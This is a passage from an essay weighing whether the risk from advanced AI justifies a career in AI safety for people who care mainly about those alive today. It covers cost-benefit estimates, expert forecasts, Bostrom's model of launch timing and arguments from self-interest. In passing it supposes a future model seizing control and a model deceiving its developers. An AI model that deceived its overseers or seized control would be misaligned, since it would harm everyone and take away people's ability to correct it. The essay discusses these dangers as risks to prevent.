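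### The cost-benefit test

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They estimate it from what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, often using the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

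Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate the government uses, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the package is worth about $517 billion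 to them alone.

They chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Both versions leave out smaller disasters and deaths in other countries.

The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking us to imagine very many worlds like ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This judgment seems plausible but has little evidence behind it. It implies that the package would remove about a twentieth of their estimated 1.85% risk. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points implies removing more than a quarter, which is optimistic for a package that other governments might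 ignore.

The package could pass this test even if its AI component were useless, because work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised costs, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. We can use the same figures to test the AI component separately. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans now alive, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by about 0.002 points, or one in 50,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/500 of that risk. This is a much easier requirement to meet than the one for the whole package.

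In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, at most half of that risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

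To test how far these numbers depend on his assumptions, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, mainly those in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone who is confident that one of those conditions holds.

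Shulman, Thornley and Jones all write about what a country should spend, which is a different question from what a citizen has reason to do. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that few people have a self-interested reason to work for a safer world, though many would benefit from one, because the person who does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They expect people who are willing to make sacrifices for others to campaign for the spending, and think longtermists are well suited to the role. A person with present-centred concern would be suited to it too, since she counts the benefit to the other eight billion people as a reason. The case is harder to make to someone who cares mainly about her own survival.

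### Overshooting, refuges and Ord's reply

Shulman and Thornley think governments should prefer this argument to the longtermist one, though both recommend spending more. One reason is that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Another is that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss would be overwhelming, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It might build underground colonies and train their residents, permanently cut off from everyone else, to restart civilisation. To pay for these measures, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley conclude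 that no democracy could adopt the policy and keep it.

They argue that settling for cost-benefit analysis would lose little. The measures that do most to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research, are mostly also good value for saving present lives, so the government would already be paying for them. Further measures would then have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point. Once the government has halved one, halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

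The main exception is refuges, well-equipped shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe. They would save only a tiny fraction of the people alive today, so they do poorly on an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a longtermist would value them highly because even a small group might be enough for humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley call such things "pure longtermist goods". They would let the government spend as much on these goods as citizens are willing to pay, just as agencies sometimes count what people would pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade citizens to contribute more, but should not press the government to spend more than citizens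 are willing to pay.

Commenting on the chapter online, Ord denied that longtermism demands too much sacrifice. Many moral views imply that it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and some of them appeal to the past. Someone might feel part of a partnership stretching back 10,000 generations and not want her generation to break it. Ord saw no reason for all these views to demand extreme sacrifices. He also thought that giving people equal weight whenever they live doesn't require such sacrifices, just as giving them equal weight wherever they live doesn't. A longtermist can hold that there are limits to what morality asks of us, and stricter limits to what a government may force people to give up. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that the world spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of gross world product. He thought this was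 close to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which is about 2% of a year's American GDP.

One of the pair answered that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up the value of an enormous number of future lives. Other arguments may avoid overshooting, but a government cannot get a figure from them for how much risk a billion dollars has to remove. The $400 billion was also spread over ten years, which is about 0.2% of GDP a year, a fifth of the share Ord suggested as a longer-term target.

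Ord seems right that a longtermist can consistently accept limits on sacrifice. But those limits must rest on something other than the sum of future lives, and a treasury official still needs to know what they are. This dispute matters less for someone choosing a career than for a government setting a budget, because a researcher who gives up a better salary for safety work makes the sacrifice herself and doesn't need voters to agree to it.

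### More recent estimates

Ord published his figures in 2020, and the other estimates of AI risk that Shulman and Thornley cite date from 2021 and 2022. Ord's 10% for AI alone implies a risk of 1.05% per decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that five people in nine would die in a catastrophe, which puts an individual's risk of dying from AI at about 0.6% per decade, more than half of the total they calculated for all three dangers.

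*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean estimate for extinction within 100 years as 14.4%, or about 1.5% per decade if the risk is constant. A minority of very high answers raises the mean considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% but a median of only 5% on a similar question, which had no time limit and asked about extinction or equally severe and permanent disempowerment. The survey was still the most recent large survey of experts in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and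 Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer forecasts from a smaller panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI is merely a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

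These forecasts do not include one for the next ten years, but we can estimate the risk over that period by assuming that the annual risk is constant between 2030 and 2050. The chance of such a catastrophe by the end of 2036 is then about 0.4% if progress is slow and 2.2% if it is rapid.

| Estimate | Outcome | Risk from AI over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, used by Shulman and Thornley | Existential catastrophe | 1.05% |
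| Mean in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Extinction | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths and Shulman and Thornley's is five billion. An individual's risk of dying in the rapid case could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%, depending on how many people die. Even at the minimum toll, a 2.2% chance means about 18 million expected deaths over the decade, and the slow case means about three million.

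There is some reason to give the rapid case more weight. A few weeks earlier, the same institute had asked its experts how long a software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. One benchmark does not measure progress in general, but this result is hard to reconcile with the slow scenario.

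Some people who build AI or work on its safety give far higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without specifying a period. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01%. People who expect disaster are more likely to take jobs in safety, so Hubinger's and Irving's views are not a fair sample of expert opinion. But someone deciding whether to join them cannot resolve the disagreement by averaging the estimates, because estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more must rest on very different ideas of how AI will develop.

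### A sizeable risk within present lifetimes

The size of the risk matters much more when only present people count than it does to a longtermist. A strong longtermist who divided her estimate of the risk by a thousand could still think enough future lives were at stake to continue, but someone who counts only present people might have to stop. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, his approximate formula gives optimal spending of zero when the risk of extinction over the decade is below about a third of 1%. The forecast for slow progress is close to that threshold even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, while the forecast for rapid progress is well above it. The threshold depends on how effective safety work is, which nobody knows. But someone who agrees with LeCun about the risk will find little reason here to work on it.

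The danger also has to come soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, their median date is 2050. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, so at least one answer must be badly wrong. A person aged 30 now would be 54 in 2050 and would almost certainly be dead by 2116.

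A longtermist would have about as much reason to prevent a danger in 2116 as one ten years away, provided she could do something about it now, but someone who counts only people alive today would have almost no reason to prevent the later one. The two agree while the danger seems close, so they can work together for years without noticing this difference. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill called such agreement fragile. If AI progress slowed and the near-term risk fell, he expected people who had joined because of that risk to do something else.

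MacAskill also feared that people who are not longtermists would hear how much AI could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and try to speed up AI development. Bostrom, who once argued from the interests of all future people, has since worked out a version of this reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which deliberately considers only people who already exist. He supposes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk has to be below a third.

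The 97% depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing, and people care about more than living longer on average. Many would refuse a gamble that probably kills their children next week, however long the survivors might live. Bostrom also considers models in which waiting makes AI safer and extra years of life are worth less the further off they are. In most of them the best delay is still short, typically less than ten years, because about 170,000 people die every day.

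Bostrom's figures weaken the case for waiting, but not the case for safety research. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, compared with less than five months if people have only their present 40 years to lose. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer system, but a man of 80 with heart disease probably cannot, and someone who cares equally about everyone now alive has to weigh their interests against each other.

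## Whether that case makes AI risk the best use of a career, and which work it favours

A problem can be well worth working on without being the best one to work on. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their package saves American lives at about $2.2 million each, which is well worth it for a government that values a citizen's life at $7 million. If we count everyone in the world, cutting the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. But a donor who can save a life for $4,500 through a good health charity would save about 18 times as many people with the same money. Someone choosing a career who cares equally about everyone now alive needs to compare the options with each other, as the donor does, rather than only check that one of them is worth the cost.

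### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made that comparison in 2022. Alexander and Nanda had just argued that the case for working on existential risk did not need longtermism, and Lifland found it suspicious that people would end up doing the same work whether they gave future people full weight or none. Counting only current lives, he estimated that saving one costs $375 through work on AI risk, $450 through animal welfare (per human-life equivalent), $1,000 through engineered pandemics, $1,250 through nuclear war and $4,500 through global health.

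The AI figure starts from an estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and that "1%" meant a hundredth of the existing risk. He used Ord's estimate of 10% for the total risk, so the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million lives saved for $3 billion, or $375 per life.

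Two of these inputs are little more than guesses, and the answer moves in proportion to both:

| Total risk from AI | Share of it that $3 billion removes | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | $75 |
| 10% | 1% | $375 |
| 2% | 1% | $1,875 |
| 10% | 0.1% | $3,750 |
| 2% | 0.1% | $18,750 |

The 50% is Irving's estimate, and the 2% is the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate for 2100 if progress is slow. The 2% covers catastrophes that need not kill everyone, so even the $1,875 figure is too favourable to AI work. With Ord's 10%, AI work is less cost-effective than global health if $3 billion removes less than about 0.08% of the risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought the share of risk removed would be substantially lower than Lifland assumed, given the projects available to fund.

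The other figures are no more certain. For pandemics, Lifland began with a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, or about $104,000 per life. The estimate was meant to be conservative, so he divided the cost by roughly a hundred. For nuclear war he assumed the same difficulty but divided the $250 billion by only ten. If he had divided by a hundred there too, nuclear war would have cost $125 per life and ranked first. Lifland did not rely on the ranking. He treated costs within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other as about equal, and concluded that a strong preference for existential risk may require caring about future people.

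The animal figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts, and Lifland's source weighted animals by neuron count. One commenter preferred to judge by how chickens behave, and thought that campaigns against factory farming might then be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk. But farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a successful campaign mostly changes how farmers keep later flocks, so hardly any of the animals it helps exist when it begins. Someone who puts chickens ahead of AI because she counts only present beings is therefore also counting some future ones.

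### Objections from both sides

Lifland's AI figure is an average over $3 billion, but a newcomer adds her effort to work that others are already doing. A commenter who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours expected the first billion dollars spent on existential risk to be very effective. But he also expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, whatever any one donor did, and guessed that returns would be 10 to 100 times lower by then. His guess would raise the cost of saving a life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, making AI work anywhere from slightly better than global health to eight times worse. Lifland replied that diminishing returns were plausible but not obvious in AI safety, because the field was so unsettled that there might be no easy opportunities for early donors to fund. He added that it was unclear whether past efforts,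 apart from recruiting people, had done more good than harm.

Another commenter noticed that Lifland had applied a century of risk to the eight billion people alive at its start. Many of them will die of other causes first, and a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of them. If people now alive have an average of 40 years left, as Bostrom supposes, and the catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the century, about 40% of them will be alive when it happens, which raises the $375 to about $940. They would also be older by then, with fewer years left to lose. The correction is smaller if most of the danger falls in the next two decades, as many people in the field believe. It also applies to global health to some extent, since a student who starts a long degree in order to give to malaria charities later will mostly save children who are not yet born.

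These figures are per dollar, but people differ much more in the work they can do than in the value of their money. Nanda accepted that he should perhaps donate to global health charities, but denied that he should therefore leave AI safety to earn money to donate, because it was hard to turn money into useful safety research and he could do the research himself. Suppose that an engineer would otherwise earn enough to give $45,000 a year to malaria charities, which saves ten lives a year. Her safety work matches this if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 800 million each year. If 5,000 people worked for 30 years and together reduced the risk from 10% to 9.9%, each would on average do about five times better than that. She may do much worse than average, particularly if she is one of the last to join or has no talent for research.

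Alexander doubted that the exercise answered anyone's question. He thought ordinary people choosing between preventing the deaths of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table of costs. Effective altruists did not follow such tables either, since the movement then spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would first have to settle many other questions, such as whether extinction is partly good because it would end factory farming. To the extent that Alexander was a longtermist, it was because he felt extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths.

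He is probably right about how most people choose, but some do choose this way. The person who told Sanjay that they could save more than 8,000 lives by other means had compared AI safety with the alternatives and stayed out. Rankings can also matter to someone who joined for other reasons and later wonders whether she should have become a doctor. In his last remark, Alexander also concedes much of what Lifland wanted, because someone who feels that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is concerned about something other than present lives.

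### How many generations it takes

A commenter on Nanda's post gave an example of how much of this concern is needed. Suppose it costs $100 billion to lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and we count the next seven generations of eight billion people each. The money then saves 56 million lives in expectation, at about $1,780 each, compared with roughly $4,500 for a malaria charity. If we count only the present generation, it saves eight million, at $12,500 each. The commenter thought even the seven-generation figure was too close to the malaria figure, and too uncertain, to justify leaving a job that funded donations to malaria charities for one in AI safety or biosecurity.

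With these numbers, reducing existential risk becomes more cost-effective than fighting malaria once we count three generations. A person who cares about her children's and grandchildren's contemporaries as much as her own would therefore favour preventing extinction, without needing any view about the far future. However, this result depends heavily on the $100 billion estimate. One commenter replied that the true price was below $10 billion, which would bring the cost for the present generation alone below $1,250 per life saved. Another expected the next $10 billion to reduce the risk by far more than 0.1 percentage points, and the last $10 billion of the $100 billion to reduce it by far less.

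People who have thought hard about this disagree about how much their own choice depends on future people. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, has mixed feelings about counting people who might never exist. He thinks the risk from AI is so large and so neglected that it would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people it affects, but he is less sure he would say so if the risk were very small. By contrast, a man who had made existential risk his career said he probably would not work on it if the future held only ten times as many people as are alive today. He found poverty and animal welfare more moving, so he needed a strong argument to switch. He also warned readers not to put much weight on this guess about himself.

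### Extinction or a catastrophe with survivors

A person's view of future people also affects which work she should do within the field. Suppose that an engineer at an AI company can join one of two teams. One tries to stop criminals from using the company's models to design a pandemic, which has a 2% chance of happening and would kill two billion people. The other tries to prevent a future model from seizing control, which has a 0.4% chance of happening and would kill all eight billion. The expected death toll is 40 million from the pandemic and 32 million from the takeover, so if both teams would remove the same share of their risk, concern for people alive today favours the first team. A longtermist would almost certainly choose the second, because civilisation could recover from the pandemic.

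The same reasoning applies to the choice between fields. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that even the worst engineered pandemic would probably leave about one person in 10,000 alive, or 800,000 people, which might be enough to rebuild. He expected a hostile AI to leave nobody. For a longtermist, this is a reason to prefer AI safety to biosecurity. For someone who counts only the living, killing 99.99% of people is practically as bad as killing everyone, and biosecurity has the added benefit of helping against ordinary epidemics. Another commenter expected most deaths from future catastrophes to come from those that fall short of extinction, because smaller disasters tend to be more common than larger ones, and wanted much better evidence before making an exception for AI.

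People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to prevent a disaster or limit its death toll than to help a small group of survivors recover, which is why Shulman and Thornley's refuges appeal mainly to longtermists. Whether a bad outcome is permanent also matters less for people alive today, since a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for 60 years would be almost as bad for them as one that lasted forever.

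Nanda did not mind if recruits worked on preventing pandemics that would kill billions without ending civilisation. He thought this work overlapped a good deal with preventing pandemics that would end it, and that by a longtermist's standards the less focused work might be 3 to 30 times less efficient. His critic replied that this was a large difference, and that if a week of reading about longtermism could make someone ten times as effective, a longtermist would have good reason to assign the reading. Both reasoned correctly from their own premises. The overlap is probably smaller in AI than in biosecurity, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, does little to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

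### Speed and delay

The two outlooks differ most over how fast AI should develop, because people now alive may die before advanced AI can improve medicine. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence gives a rule for how long they should wait. He assumes that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before a superintelligence is launched and a 1 in 1,400 chance afterwards, and that the risk of the launch killing everyone falls by a constant proportion each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

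(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Suppose that the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about two percentage points of it. But it also exposes everyone to a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that already had an 80% chance of success, and this costs them about two points as well. The gain is slightly larger at first, and after eight months it no longer is.

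| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The waits are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula. When safety research makes little progress, the model favours launching at an appalling level of risk, because people would die while waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. (A reader who rebuilt the model found that one entry in the published table is wrong. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years and not 14.)

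In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research goes fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study. The best plan is then often to hurry until such a system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If medicine found a way to slow ageing without advanced AI, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom says he is not recommending any of this as policy, partly because an attempted pause might push the work into military programmes or less careful countries. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder had already found that a gamble with a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and worried that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

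A commenter on Nanda's post put the case against a pause more simply. If a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it saves 80 million present lives in expectation. But about 68 million people will die each year, so if advanced AI could have saved them all, the pause loses 680 million lives. That assumption is extreme, because new treatments need long trials, as Bostrom himself notes, and then have to reach patients in poor countries. If AI would have prevented fewer than about one in eight of those deaths, the pause saves more lives than it loses.

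Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who is not a longtermist, but thought that most work in the field involves no such trade-off, including safety research, testing, basic regulation and coordination with China. He considered his own work on interpretability good on most moral views. Bostrom's model supports his view of research. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, with a life expectancy of 700 years. If better research makes the risk fall by 10% a year, waiting is better and raises life expectancy to about 910 years.

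Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly objected to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that people want something very different from maximising their own years of healthy life. He cares about future generations himself, and expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. An online summary, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says the paper also omits the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction and how much people care about humanity continuing, apart from their concern for their own families.

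Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that he does not think the interests of existing people are all that matters, but that they may be one part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but its results change a great deal when other considerations are added. The reader who corrected the table also calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The launch was delayed by at least four years in every case in the table.

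Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk of extinction stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the rest live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that launching raises average life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable, although he heads the list of such thresholds in his paper "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, even if the numbers match.

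The disagreement matters to someone choosing a job mainly if the job is to bring about a long pause. A campaigner who counts only present people would have to believe that the risk is high, that time would reduce it quickly and that the delay would not hold back medicine too much. A longtermist could support the same campaign while expecting each year of delay to reduce the risk much less. In another online discussion, a commenter who considers the danger high thought that delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years would probably make sense even for present people, especially if weaker systems could reduce deaths in the meantime. He gave about a 7% chance that the world will come close to doing as much as present people's interests require.

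## Self-preservation, family and attachment to humanity

Many people find it easier to fear for themselves or their children than for eight billion strangers. This fear might therefore bring people into AI safety who are unmoved by estimates of expected deaths. People can also be partial to humanity as a whole, and several philosophers have looked for reasons to protect humanity's future that do not depend on weighing everyone's interests equally.

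### The chance of dying young

In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), a 23-year-old man living in the UK, estimated the risk that AI posed to him personally. He had watched people introduce AI safety through longtermism and get stuck arguing about total utilitarianism and tiny probabilities, and they still had to make the case about AI afterward.

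He combined three sources. A report by Ajeya Cotra gave a probability that AGI would arrive in each future year. A report by Joseph Carlsmith gave a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if it did arrive. UK actuarial tables gave the chance that a man of his age would die in each year from any cause. He multiplied Cotra's probabilities by 7.9% and added up the results to 2052, which gave a 3.7% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. The tables gave a 5.3% chance of death over the same 30 years. AI's share of the combined risk was therefore 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. He noted that no single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so the largest would be about 1.3% at most, well below AI.

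The 3.7% implies a chance of about 47% that AGI arrives by 2052, which is still close to the 40% or so by 2050 implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The 7.9% is more doubtful. One commenter pointed out that Carlsmith was mainly estimating the risk that humanity loses power to AI, which need not kill everyone. Another noted that Carlsmith had since more than doubled his estimate. The author thought the published figures were probably biased upwards, because almost everyone who had analysed the question seriously was already worried about it. His own guesses were higher still.

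He had also left out other catastrophes. A commenter added nuclear war to the spreadsheet, assuming a 0.39% chance each year of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that it would kill any given Briton. These figures imply about a 5.7% chance of dying in a nuclear war over 30 years, which is higher than the chance of dying from AI and slightly higher than that from all ordinary causes combined. Nuclear war then becomes his most likely cause of early death, and AI's share of the risk falls to about 25%. He accepted the point and amended the post.

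The LessWrong user nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection, that the 41% should not guide anyone's choices. Someone who dies young is more likely to have been killed by a bus than by Alzheimer's disease, but this gives a young man no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's. The 41% would be the right guide only for someone who valued every year of his life equally until 2052 and put no value on any year after that. Over the author's whole lifetime, AI could account for at most 7.9% of his risk of death, with other causes accounting for the rest.

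The author largely agreed, but replied that an early death takes away more years than a late one. A man who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas a man of 23 who avoids being hit by a bus probably has 60 years left. This suggests that years of life lost are a better measure than the percentages in either man's argument. If an AI catastrophe would shorten the author's life by about 40 years on average, a 3.7% risk of it lowers his life expectancy by about a year and a half. He could reasonably want somebody to prevent such a substantial loss.

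### One person's share of the risk

Shulman and Thornley acknowledged, however, that a purely self-interested person does best to leave the work of prevention to others, because whoever does it gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose again that 5,000 people work for 30 years and together lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. Each of them lowers it by one in five million on average. For a woman with 40 years left to live, this is worth about four minutes of extra life expectancy. If she expects a good outcome to give her Bostrom's 1,400 years, it is worth about two and a half hours. She would get more from a smoke alarm. Yet the same career saves 1,600 lives in expectation if she counts everyone, and how good a reason she has depends on where between these extremes she draws the line:

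| Whom she counts | Number of people | Lives her career saves in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | 1 | 0.0000002 |
| Herself and four relatives | 5 | 0.000001 |
| Her town | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Her country | 70 million | 14 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 1,600 |

Love of country could thus justify a career in AI safety, while love of family alone could not. The exceptions are the few people with far more influence than average. If the head of an AI company could lower the risk by a percentage point by delaying a launch, the delay would be worth almost five months of life to her, so she might have a selfish reason to order it.

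AISafetyIsNotLongtermist doubted that self-interest was enough to justify the work, because one person's effect is tiny, as it is in work on climate change. He appealed instead to duty and virtue. Because the danger was real for most people alive, he could see his work as worthwhile, and not as indulging in an "abstract nerdy problem" while neglecting malaria nets. Such duties do not weaken when a person's contribution is small. Someone may refuse to drop litter, for example, even though one more wrapper would make no visible difference. But a nurse can take the same pride in her work, so virtue alone does not favour AI safety over nursing.

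One commenter argued that if "virtue" just meant caring about other people, the author was really reasoning from consequences. The author replied that he does work on AI safety for its consequences, but that the work also makes sense from other perspectives that "better feed in to my motivation system". He seems to justify the work by concern for everyone and to draw some of his motivation from the thought of his own death. The free-rider problem doesn't undermine this, because it shows only that self-interest is a poor justification, and fear can still motivate someone to do what he has other good reasons to do.

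Lifland was less forgiving in a footnote to *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). He argued that people who cared only about themselves, their families or a small community would very likely do best to enjoy themselves, which was unlikely to involve "hunkering down and solving AI alignment". He conceded that the motive might be useful, but warned against relying on incoherent justifications. He also thought it arbitrary to ignore future people while caring equally about distant ones, and likened his objection to Derek Parfit's criticism of the theory that each person should pursue only her own interests. Parfit thought that theory unstable because it requires impartiality between the times in a person's life but not between people.

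Lifland is right about someone who cares *only* about her family, but almost everyone gives strangers some weight. A mother might value her daughter's life a thousand times as much as a stranger's, but on the figures above, strangers would still provide nearly all the justification for her career, because there are eight billion of them. Her position is coherent as long as she doesn't claim to be lowering her daughter's risk by much.

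Fear may also affect how well people work. One reader said the post had made him feel for the first time that AI might kill him and not just "humanity" in the abstract. Another worried that telling people in detail how they might die would make them less playful and imaginative, and lead them to choose worse projects. He thought a visceral sense of danger might suit people carrying out a known plan better than people still working out what the problem is, as much of AI safety is. A third was more afraid that some young effective altruists would die from suicide or risky activities in the next decade than from any existential risk. The post's author shared this concern and said it had been his biggest hesitation about posting. Nobody in the discussion had data on any of these effects.

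### Children and grandchildren

A career that adds four minutes to a woman's life expectancy adds only about eight minutes to her child's, if the child has 80 years left to live, so parents face the free-rider problem too. But parents do a great deal for their children without calculating the return. Parents also have reason to care about the more distant future. A woman of 60 has little selfish interest in what AI might do in 2100, but a grandchild born this year would be 74 then and might have grandchildren of their own.

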